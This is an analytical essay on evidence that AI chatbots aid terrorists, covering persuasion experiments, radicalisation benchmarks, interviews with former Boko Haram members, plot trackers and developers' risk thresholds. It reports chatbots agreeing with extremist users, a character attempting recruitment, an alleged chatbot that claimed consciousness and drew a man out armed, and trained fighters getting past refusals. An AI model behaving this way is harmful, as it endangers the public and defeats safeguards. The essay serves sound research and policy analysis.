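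This is good evidence that a company could not quietly convert millions of users to a cause, at least by this method. It is weaker evidence about people with extremist sympathies, because they may raise the subject themselves, and do so repeatedly.

### From an opinion to an act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured how chatbots affected both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Talking with a chatbot made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, on a scale where 0 means no correlation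 and 1 means a perfect one.

Those correlations are rough, because the second experiment compared only eight versions. By a simple calculation, its result is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. In an exploratory analysis, the chatbots mainly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the petition, but mainly got signatures from people who did. This fits Giustozzi's description of *Inspire* as a magazine for the already converted. If extremist material works similarly, a survey of the general public could find almost no change of opinion and miss a real effect on sympathisers.

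Signing a petition, however, takes a minute and carries little risk. Someone who joins a violent group risks prison or death, and usually has to find other members and convince them that he isn't an informer. Persuasion's effect on even small acts may not last. In the 2026 comparison with fundraisers, the AI persuaded people to give much more of a £1 bonus to charity, but it had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

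To measure recruitment to violence directly, researchers would have to let a chatbot try to persuade people drawn to a violent movement to join it, and no researcher could ethically run that experiment. Ethics boards expect researchers to get informed consent and to protect participants from serious harm. Participants who know that a chatbot may try to recruit them will probably be on their guard. If the chatbot does recruit someone, the researchers can't be sure of undoing the effect. They also have to consider people outside the experiment, whom a new recruit might attack.

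Even milder studies need precautions. One board reviewed the risks that Goldstein and colleagues' experiment posed to respondents, and another reviewed the risks to society. Respondents learned afterwards that the articles came from propaganda sources and might be false, which is a reasonable remedy for a mistaken belief about a border wall. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts from their experiments with debaters and fundraisers, because the others often contained personal details and someone could have used them to train a more persuasive model.

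Violence is also too rare for an ordinary experiment to detect a change in it. Suppose one person in 100,000 would attempt an attack, and talking with a certain chatbot doubled that rate. A trial would need more than two million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Yet if ten million people had such conversations, the doubling would mean a hundred more attackers. Researchers can't tell from an average change in survey answers whether a rare effect like this exists.

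### Testing the chatbot instead of the user

Researchers can avoid these ethical problems by studying what a chatbot says to an invented user. The simplest studies of this kind test whether a model will try to persuade at all. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to persuade people on harmful subjects, including radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never agreed, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request without a jailbreak. These results don't show whether the attempts would succeed.

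But someone who is becoming radicalised may never ask a chatbot for propaganda. He may only complain, and find that the chatbot agrees with him. To study this, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, sent ten chatbots messages expressing antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*. Each conversation represented a user who was first encountering extremist ideas, hardening in existing beliefs, or moving towards harmful action. The researchers coded about 1,800 responses by type and rated their risk from 1 to 5.

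Arya, a chatbot from the far-right social network Gab, gave high-risk responses 162 times out of 180. Mainstream chatbots did so about once in 30 responses, and those sold as companions did worse than general-purpose ones. The riskier responses more often endorsed a conspiracy theory than directly incited violence. A test that checked only for calls to violence or attack instructions would have missed those endorsements. Claude was the only model that consistently calmed conversations while recognising where they might be heading.

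Mainstream chatbots' average risk score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. That increase could come from half the responses getting one point worse, or from one in eight going from the best score to the worst. The low overall rate of high-risk responses fits the first explanation better. Scores changed little as the scenarios moved closer to harmful action, although a careful listener would have become more worried.

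The Christchurch Call Foundation and the Canadian non-profit Digital Public Square have developed a benchmark for how AI chatbots handle conversations involving radicalisation to violence. The foundation grew out of an agreement between governments and technology companies after a terrorist livestreamed his murder of 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019. Windeler and Rice explain in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that earlier tests seldom used long conversations, concentrated on deliberate requests for extremist content, and made too little use of experts on extremism.

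The benchmark has three stages. Its developers first write opening messages that a vulnerable person might send, based on published evidence about extremists. A panel checks whether the messages are realistic, and some of its members work with people leaving violent movements. Software then plays the user in a conversation with the chatbot. Finally, human and AI judges score the whole conversation, and the developers check the AI judges against the experts' scores.

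By November 2026 the benchmark had a name, Elevate, and its developers had tested 11 chatbots. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviews Mackenzie Rice, who leads the work at the foundation. Rice says that most safety work on terrorism deals with operational misuse, which for her includes producing propaganda as well as planning attacks. Her team wanted to study an earlier stage, when a person's motivation to do harm is still developing.

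Elevate has two kinds of scenario. In some, the user looks for information, and the chatbot should recognise the danger and decline to answer fully. These resemble ordinary refusal tests. In others, the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making the user's views more extreme. These come closer to measuring propaganda value.

A chatbot fails a scenario if a majority of the judges fail it. Rice says the experts disagreed about where to draw the line, since many people who vent to a chatbot are not on their way to violence. Requiring a majority is sensible, but it gives a narrow split the same result as a unanimous vote. Knowing how much the judges disagreed would help a developer decide how often to interrupt someone who is merely upset. The foundation and VPI, an institute linked to the research network VOX-Pol, have also written a report calling for tests designed around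 particular threats, according to VOX-Pol's *Upcoming Webinar* (2026).

Both benchmarks test chatbots directly on extremist topics, which the persuasion experiments mostly can't do. But simulated users can't be radicalised, so a bad score shows that the chatbot said something experts consider harmful, not that it would change anyone's views.

### Whether a conversation differs from a leaflet

Sceptics can point to a long history of media scares. Communication researchers have largely abandoned the idea that a message produces the same belief in everyone who receives it. People ignore most of what they see, interpret the rest through what they already believe, and talk it over with people they trust. Becoming a terrorist also usually involves contact with other people. Gill and colleagues found that those who learned about attacks online were also more likely to have met fellow extremists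 in person. On this view, AI mostly adds to propaganda that few people read and fewer act on.

Dukić and colleagues reply that a chatbot differs from a leaflet because the conversation is private, can continue for months, and has no friend present to object. Many chatbots also tend to agree with their users. An article for GNET cites research suggesting that this agreement can make people's attitudes more extreme and make them overconfident, and warns that an unstable person may take it as confirmation of a violent fantasy. The institute also concluded from its earlier work that one-to-one conversations matter more in radicalisation than general exposure to extremist content.

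The two sides may disagree more about what chatbots can do than about how radicalisation works. If people need social contact to become violent, a chatbot's effect depends partly on whether it can provide that contact. A companion chatbot that remembers a person's grievances and answers at any hour offers some of what a friend does, but it can't belong to a movement the person wants to join or introduce them to other members.

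Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the British government, talked to a Character.AI character that claimed to be an Islamic State commander, and it tried to recruit him. He has warned that terrorist groups could build chatbots to recruit people. Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, takes the warning seriously but points out that someone probably made the character as a joke, and that users would have to seek out such a chatbot. As of December 2025, he knew of only one confirmed case in which a chatbot had helped someone radicalise himself towards political violence, involving a young man who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021.

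One case in several years suggests that the effect is rare, but the count is probably incomplete. Researchers can collect copies of a magazine, but a private conversation usually becomes known only if the police or the company look at it. Someone whom a chatbot talked out of violence would be even harder to find.

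## What known cases of terrorist use show

Private conversations with a chatbot seldom become public, but people who leave a terrorist group can describe how it used one. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published a study of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement that has been fighting in Nigeria since 2009, based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) reports that she had worked on the movement for almost a decade and still had to build a lot of trust before people would talk. Earlier research had mostly relied on what jihadists posted in forums and Telegram groups. Because groups want people to see their propaganda and have good reason to hide their planning, that research was likely to find mostly propaganda.

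The people Juelich interviewed included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine. They came from two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and a group known as JAS. Their accounts cover AI use in 2023 and 2024, and one person could also describe 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*.

### Specialists who put the questions

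HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* gives a detailed summary of what they said. The factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Before attacks, members asked for help identifying captured equipment, fixing weapons and making explosive devices more powerful. They also asked for tactical advice during operations and for suggestions afterwards about what had gone wrong. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes made sense.

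Few fighters typed the questions themselves. Each faction set up specialist teams, and ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts their size at five to 20 people. Lower-ranking fighters generally had no access, so they sent questions to commanders or the team, who relayed the answers. Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State had been visiting ISWAP's camps since 2023 to train selected commanders. One session included 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The visitors also supplied laptops and helped with paid subscriptions. JAS got its training through other jihadist contacts.

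This arrangement may have made the chatbots more useful than they would be to a lone beginner. Rodriguez and colleagues found that novices in a laboratory often got wrong advice after asking vague questions. A trained team can learn to ask better questions and hear from the fighters whether the answers worked. It can also keep working after losing a member, which the forum course that Stenersen studied could not.

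The chatbots refused some requests about weapons, explosives and attack planning. Former members said trained users could get past these refusals, and ADF Magazine quotes a description of the restrictions as "manageable rather than prohibitive". Juelich didn't assess the latest safeguards, which AI companies say have improved significantly since 2024, according to ASIS International. But GAO's investigators got attack plans from four leading chatbots in spring 2026, so the improvements hadn't stopped persistent users by then.

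### The motorcycles and the trenches

One of the questions to AI that mattered in battle was about jumping motorcycles, not about weapons. Trenches around a Nigerian military base had stopped an ISWAP assault by men on motorcycles. A former member told Juelich that the fighters had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film and used AI to learn how to do it. *Incident 1624* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, cites her report that eighteen fighters died in training, eight mastered the jump, and fighters crossed the trenches in a later assault.

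ISWAP already had the men, the weapons, the motorcycles and a plan, but the trench had stopped them. Knowing how to jump it was a missing rung near the top of Musheno's ladder. Most graders would still see nothing dangerous in a question about jumping a ditch on a motorcycle. A stunt rider might ask it, and Juelich told the news agency AFP that such requests are not necessarily nefarious. A refusal test would have little reason to include the question, and a harm score for the answer would probably be close to zero.

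The chatbot could describe a technique, but the riders had to get the skill by practising, as Kenney would have predicted. If the 18 who died and the eight who succeeded were everyone who trained, about seven in ten died. Another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," but this group had AI and still lost men to trial and error. The published accounts don't show whether the advice was sound and the stunt deadly anyway, or whether bad advice killed some of the riders.

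It is also unclear how much the jump achieved. In *The Handler Was the App*, former State Department official Dexter Ingram writes that the fighters then took the base, but other accounts report only that they crossed the trenches. The database's editors think this was an assault on the town of Kukawa in November 2024, because a Nigerian news report from the time describes motorcyclists crossing trenches there. The news report doesn't mention AI. Judging by its web address, it was about the army's "decisive defeat" of Boko Haram, so if the editors have the right battle, ISWAP crossed the trenches but lost.

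### What former members can tell us

HSToday notes that Juelich's study doesn't measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS International quotes a bolder-sounding passage from the study, in which several improvements together "enabled complex operations" that would be "impossible with any single enhancement alone". But that passage compares the effect of several improvements with that of one, not what the group could do with and without AI.

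Boko Haram was already dangerous before it used AI. It had more than a decade of fighting experience, bomb-makers, seasoned commanders and internet access. Juelich told AFP that chatbots added step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions. This supports Hadley's argument that a chatbot can help by selecting and combining public information. However, the foreigners who taught commanders to use chatbots may have taught them other things too. More effective attacks after 2023 could therefore be partly due to the foreigners' other training, money and equipment, or to another year of fighting. A commander who had lost 60 men might also have learned without AI to send 20 instead of 200.

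Trials by RAND and Active Site showed that people are also poor judges of how much a chatbot has helped them. A bomb-maker gets better feedback than someone writing a plan, because he can see whether a device works, but he still can't know what he would have made in the same time without the chatbot.

The 57 interviews were with 27 people, about two each on average, so they are not 57 independent accounts. Repeated interviews can show whether someone's story stays the same, but not whether it is true. Because the factions restricted access to AI, some of the 27 may have known about its use only secondhand. Former members might also exaggerate to seem important, or leave things out to avoid trouble. But people from rival factions gave similar accounts, which makes it less likely that the story started with one man's boast. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France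 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find.

Ingram describes the evidence as "field testimony, not server logs". The companies' logs could show what the fighters asked and what answers they got, which would resolve much of the uncertainty. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), the security expert Rebecca Hersman points out that companies, intelligence agencies and researchers each have part of the information. But even complete logs wouldn't show what the group could have done with only a search engine and its own experts.

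The resources the factions committed to AI are better evidence of its usefulness than praise for it. They gave the work to trusted people and kept specialist teams running, which suggests that their leaders thought the answers were useful. But the leaders could have been wrong, as Libya's were about much of their weapons programme. Boko Haram's foreign contacts also paid some of the costs, which weakens the evidence.

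### Counting plots that involved AI

Other researchers have collected cases from many countries. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, analyses twelve violent plots in which people used chatbots. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague published it in October 2026. The three researchers had identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. They left out the use of AI to make propaganda because they wanted to know how AI affected operations.

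That separation is useful, but the evidence in a single case can be limited. ICCT's opening example is a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police allege that he used AI "in the potential planning of an attack". We can't tell from this what he asked, whether the answer was correct or whether he needed it.

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a larger tracker. Ingram reports that it has logged more than 30 public cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant for terrorism or mass violence. The tracker links these cases to at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. Hadley expects the count to look small before long. He also warns that it reflects the past, because prosecutions deal with what people did months or years earlier, and that prosecutions miss anyone who was never charged.

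These are good reasons to think the tracker undercounts the use of AI, but we can't infer from them how many of the deaths AI contributed to. Suppose a man asks a chatbot when a market opens and then kills ten people there. All ten deaths would be linked to AI, although he could have found the opening hours on the market's website. A single attack with many victims can also account for much of a total like this one.

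A record that a plotter used AI doesn't show whether the AI helped him. He may have learned something from the chatbot that he couldn't have learned otherwise, saved a week, or only read what he already knew. The chatbot may even have misled him and weakened his plot. Gill and colleagues had the same difficulty when they studied the internet. Far more people in their sample had used it to prepare for an attack than to get past a specific obstacle.

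A rise in the number of cases is also hard to interpret. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) summarises work by Broekaert and Webber, who found that plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025. Some of that increase would have happened even if chatbots were useless to attackers, because more people were using them in general. If 40 percent of people of a plotter's age regularly use a chatbot, about 12 of every 30 plotters should be users too. Investigators who searched their phones would probably find some questions related to the plot.

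None of these collections compares plotters who used AI with similar plotters who didn't. Even such a comparison might not show whether AI helped, since AI users might complete more attacks because they were more determined to begin with. The same problem applies to the online searches that Schumann and colleagues studied.

Counting only operational help also leaves out cases in which a chatbot allegedly supplied the motive. Ingram describes a lawsuit that a father filed after the death of his son, a Florida man with no extremist ideology. According to the suit, Google's Gemini convinced the son that it was a conscious being in captivity, and he went armed to a site near Miami's airport to intercept a truck that never came. Google says that Gemini is built not to encourage violence, and that it repeatedly told the man it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line. The case is unproven, and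 it isn't terrorism. If the allegation is right, Gemini's false claims gave him no operational uplift but led him to go out armed to look for a target.

### The argument in *CTC Sentinel*

Two months before Juelich's study appeared, *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, by Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, made the sceptics' case in *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Their argument is based on affordance theory. The psychologist James J. Gibson used "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. A technology's affordances are what people can do with it, whether or not its designers intended those uses. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA found a use for a Swiss pocket timer made to remind motorists about their parking meters.

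People can misjudge what a tool lets them do. A hidden affordance is a real use that is hard to notice, while a false affordance is an apparent use that doesn't exist, like a door painted on a wall. A chatbot that gives a confident but wrong answer about a weapon has a false affordance, because the user thinks he has gained an ability when he hasn't. This resembles the difference between self-efficacy and skill in the model that Lemieux and colleagues applied to *Inspire*. Terrorists' enthusiasm for a tool therefore doesn't prove that it works.

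Glazzard and colleagues then judge AI by its capability, availability and effect. They drew these criteria from two older checklists of traits that make a technology attractive to terrorists, such as being cheap, simple, reliable and hard to detect. They acknowledge that nobody has tested either checklist. On capability, they expect AI to make propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but they see little sign of new abilities. They think AI is widely available, though they note that only 13 percent of people in Chad were online in 2025. On effect, they doubt that more propaganda will win many more recruits when everyone's output is growing and attention is scarce.

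Glazzard and colleagues explain some of the alarm about terrorist use of AI as an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem true. People may also hesitate to question the claim in case they look careless or uninformed. A claim that spreads this way can still be true. Their better argument is that many of the forecasts rest on imagined cases and few on demonstrated use.

Hadley replied in the same journal that he agreed with nearly all of this reasoning but thought terrorists' preference for mundane tools was a reason to worry more about abliterated models. If terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, he argued, then an abliterated model on a private computer is close to ideal for them. It needs no account, no company sees the conversations, and nobody can withdraw it.

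Hadley's description fits some stripped models better than others. A small one runs on an ordinary computer but may give poor answers. He concedes that the largest is far beyond what one person could run at home, so someone would have to host it as a service, and that host could see the conversations. At present, the cheap and private model may not be the most useful one.

### How the argument looks after Juelich's study

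Juelich's evidence counts against the claim that operational use is mostly hypothetical. Two factions had specialist teams, regular training and rules about access by 2024, well before the sceptics published. Her study also weakens the point about poor internet access, because one team with a laptop and a connection can answer questions for many fighters, even around Lake Chad, where Boko Haram fights and few people are online.

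Jihadists' respect for religious authority didn't keep these factions away from AI either. One former commander said, "God has helped us, and so will AI." Baele and Brace's "legitimacy hazard" may still apply to sermons, since followers have more reason to object to a machine interpreting scripture than to one explaining how to repair an engine.

The study is fairly consistent with the sceptics' view that AI does not give terrorists new abilities. Most of the help that former members described was with things Boko Haram already did, which Glazzard and colleagues call efficiency. CSIS likewise expects the effect of such tools to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". But small gains add up when a group attacks often, and this war has already killed about 43,000 people.

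Affordance theory also explains the motorcycle episode fairly well. A chatbot's ability to help with a stunt was a hidden affordance, in the sense that few people testing for terrorist misuse would have thought of it. The sceptics use the theory to argue that imagined catastrophes distract from what terrorists actually do, but it also suggests that a list of forbidden subjects will miss some of the help terrorists find useful.

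The evidence partly supports Hadley's position. Boko Haram did adopt cheap, adaptable tools quickly, as he would expect. But the six that former members named are all ordinary commercial services, so this isn't evidence that terrorists are turning to stripped models. They may turn to such models if companies get better at detecting terrorist users, or because a model on a laptop works offline. Hadley also doubted that terrorist organisations would adopt AI faster than businesses, since its benefits often come only after an organisation changes how it works. The two factions seem to have made such changes within about two years.

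Many outlets covered the study within weeks. A reader who sees it six times may think that six investigations agree, but all the reports rest on interviews with the same 27 people. The wording has also become stronger in the retelling. ICCT, for example, writes that the research "demonstrated" how terrorist groups use chatbots to improve their operations. The interviews are good evidence that the factions used chatbots for operations, but the claim of improvement rests on what former members believed, and nobody has checked it against records of attacks from before and after the factions began using chatbots.

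Real use also differs from the tests. Human uplift trials have mostly given biological tasks to people working alone or in small teams, while Boko Haram's teams served experienced fighters who wanted help with ordinary weapons and tactics. The July pilot of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark stopped after one question, whereas these users had training and kept trying. They also lost 18 lives in practice, which no laboratory trial could allow. The trials may therefore be a better guide to the risk from a lone beginner than from an armed group, which needs less help but can do more with what it gets.

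Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, infers that training similar to Boko Haram's has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organisation usually shares techniques among them. Some former members also said Boko Haram had considered mass-casualty weapons, though The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes her as writing that its use of AI "remains conventional". Neither faction has managed to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their experience with chatbots so far is a poor guide to whether AI would change that, because fighters can find motorcycles and dig a practice trench almost anywhere but can't set up a makeshift laboratory as easily.

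## How developers and governments turn results into thresholds

The largest AI developers decide how dangerous a model is using capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. The misuse thresholds mostly concern cyberattacks and weapons that could kill thousands of people, so Boko Haram's questions about motorcycles and tactics would hardly have counted toward them.

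### Who gets help, and how much

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have similar ones. The table paraphrases all three companies' 2025 wording. OpenAI was still applying its 2025 framework to new models in September 2026, although it had announced a rewrite.

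| Threshold | Who gets help | How much | Toward what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do all the work itself | Enough to succeed | A highly dangerous new threat, or any regulated or new biological threat if the model works alone |
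| Anthropic, lower level | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help | Getting and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Anthropic, higher level | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Substantial uplift | Developing such weapons |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to moderate resources | Enough to add to the expected harm | Severe harm from such weapons |

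OpenAI's High threshold is close to a definition of operational uplift because it specifies a person, a task and a baseline. The baseline is fixed at 2021, before ChatGPT, so it should catch gains that build up across releases. But it is hard to recreate in 2026 because AI has written some of the web pages that a control group would use.

None of these thresholds gives a number of people. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that High could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. In the Active Site trial, about one novice in 15 completed the core laboratory tasks without AI. A model that doubled that rate would enable only about seven more novices in every hundred. The wording of the thresholds doesn't make clear whether that increase is "meaningful".

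### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. It also judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

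OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union. It acknowledges that some tests can rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has. As models improve, these tests therefore stop providing reassurance before anyone has strong evidence of danger.

The same document gives "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters" as an example of its lowest tier of chemical and biological capability. StrongREJECT's grader would probably rate such an answer highly for specificity. To reach the next tier, the model must help a novice succeed by providing information that a non-specialist would struggle to find elsewhere.

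Cyber capability is easier to test than biological capability because attacking an isolated copy of a program takes much the same skill as attacking the original. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated the score, since in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used one it remembered instead. The company's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without advice, and it found new flaws and broke into both. Astra became the first model OpenAI classed as Critical for cybersecurity. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so decisions about biology depend more on inference.

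OpenAI's thresholds compare a model with older tools, but its safeguards can depend on its competitors. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, the Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to relax its own. OpenAI must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) contrasts this with OpenAI's earlier rule against releasing any model above "medium risk". The new rule makes some sense because refusing help that an attacker can easily get elsewhere prevents little. But if every developer had such a rule, they could all lower their safeguards towards those of the least careful one.

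### Why ordinary terrorism has no threshold

OpenAI tracks a capability in its Preparedness Framework only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Net new" means the same kind of attacker couldn't have caused the harm on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021.

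Most terrorist attacks don't meet all of these criteria. Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people without AI. A model that let any beginner do the same might count as net new, but each attack would still fall far short of thousands of casualties. The September 11 attacks were severe enough, but the hijackers needed no new technology.

The threshold in the May 2026 framework is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. McVeigh's bomb would meet it, but conventional explosives don't fall under any of the framework's four categories, which are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control of a model.

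OpenAI defends the high bar in its Preparedness Framework as a way to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size. This is a good reason to study pandemics closely, but a weaker reason to leave smaller attacks out of capability testing. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people means ten expected deaths a year. A yearly attack that kills ten people has the same expected toll, but only the larger attack could qualify under the framework.

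### Extremism as forbidden content

Developers test how their models respond to extremists, but they usually treat extremism as a matter of forbidden content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) assesses biological, chemical and cyber help as capabilities, but covers extremism in a different chapter, in a table with hate, gore and sexual material. The extremism score is the share of difficult conversations in which the model produced nothing that OpenAI's rules forbid.

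GPT-5.4 scored 1.000 on extremism, GPT-5.5 scored 0.925, and the three GPT-5.6 models scored 0.962, 0.981 and 0.981. The smallest test that could produce these scores has 53 conversations, with four failures for GPT-5.5 and one or two for each GPT-5.6 model. If the test was that small, the apparent improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 is a difference of only two or three answers. The scores don't show whether a failed answer praised an attack or helped someone plan one.

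Another row of the table, "violent illicit behavior", covers violent roleplay, violent ideation and help with violent acts. A model could score worse there for writing a violent story or for giving an attacker useful advice, although only the advice would provide operational uplift. Neither row has a baseline.

By September, OpenAI had added harder tests of whether Astra would help with violence. They included long conversations in which no single message revealed violent intentions, and jailbreak attempts to get help with violence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles requests involving violent attack planning and fraud more safely than its predecessor when it can take actions for the user. Like other refusal tests, these measure willingness, not uplift.

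Other developers report even less. Heath found that Anthropic's reports on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list extremism among their red-teaming scenarios, while Google's report on Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI defined extremism in the reports he examined. He adds that OpenAI's framework for severe risks mentions terrorists as possible users of chemical and biological weapons.

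The content approach resembles how governments regulate social media. The EU gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after authorities report it. Technology companies also share digital fingerprints of known extremist files so each can recognise copies. Heath points out that this system detects pieces of content, not misuse of a model. A chatbot can write a new answer for every user, and a practical answer may contain nothing that looks extremist.

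### Persuasion leaves and partly returns

OpenAI used to track persuasion alongside biological and cyber capabilities. Its Critical level for persuasion was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In April 2025 the company removed the category because persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need solutions across society, and said it would rely on its usage rules and on investigations of influence operations. In his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risks.

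OpenAI's position is consistent with its five criteria, because persuasion usually works slowly and people can answer a false claim before it leads to a disaster. Researchers can measure chatbots' effects on opinions, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in tens of thousands of people. It is harder to decide how large an average change would count as severe, especially if the real danger is a rare person who turns violent.

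Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. The threshold covers influence itself and doesn't require the model to teach anyone a skill.

OpenAI brought persuasion back into its rules in the May 2026 framework under the name harmful manipulation, which the EU's code of practice for AI developers lists as a systemic risk. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has set no tiers for harmful manipulation. The company thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is reasonable for influence campaigns, which depend on accounts and audiences that a laboratory test can't reproduce. But monitoring can't stop a dangerous model from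 being released, and it doesn't cover open-weight models.

OpenAI's examples of harmful manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. A companion chatbot that encouraged one lonely sympathiser to attack strangers would resemble none of these. Google DeepMind's wording could cover such a chatbot, but only if the expected harm was severe enough. So neither company has a clear threshold for propaganda value to a terrorist group.

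### Adding safeguards before the evidence is in

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards as a precaution, because its plan-writing trial had not settled whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. The company added filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and better protection against theft of the model.

OpenAI has made similar decisions. Later in 2025, it chose to treat its GPT-5 reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused the work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. After more tests, it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

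The precaution gave OpenAI more than three weeks of protection that it would have lost by waiting for proof. In biology, the wait could be far longer. If a company waited for a laboratory trial like Active Site's before adding safeguards, its model would usually be obsolete by the time it added them.

People can easily mistake precautionary safeguards for a finding of danger. A developer may be unable to rule out uplift because the model is very capable or because the tests are poor. Opus 4's safeguards are therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic was uncertain than that the model could have helped a novice build a weapon. Adding safeguards as a precaution may also reduce a developer's incentive to find out whether the model provides uplift, since an expensive trial no longer affects whether it adds safeguards at that level.

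This kind of precaution also needs a threshold. The companies have none for conventional terrorist attacks, so they don't have to rule out that a model provides uplift for such attacks.

### What governments test

American government testing has a similar gap. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies until 1 August to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. It also ordered a classified process for testing advanced cyber capabilities and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main industry contact on AI testing, has agreements with several leading developers that cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The agreements therefore include terrorism only when it involves one of those subjects.

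Heath finds much the same elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute tests for criminal misuse but doesn't name terrorism separately, and neither does the EU's code of practice. The EU has the strongest powers, since it can demand access to models and fine their developers. A voluntary United Nations guide deals specifically with AI and violent extremism but places no duties on developers. A bill in the US Congress would require intelligence officials to assess terrorists' use of generative AI every year for six years, but it would not require anyone to test a model.

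Officials could reply that "terrorism" describes who commits an act and why, while "cyber" and "biological" describe capabilities. A test of biological uplift is useful whether the attacker is a terrorist, a criminal or a soldier, and OpenAI's High threshold is explicitly about terrorism by non-state actors. A separate terrorism test might only repeat existing capability tests.

That reply is convincing when the terrorist wants a pathogen, but it doesn't address bombs, guns, surveillance or advice on avoiding the police, which are much closer to what terrorists usually want. GAO's bombing scenario, for example, falls outside the Center's three subjects, although GAO's power-grid attack scenario might involve cybersecurity.

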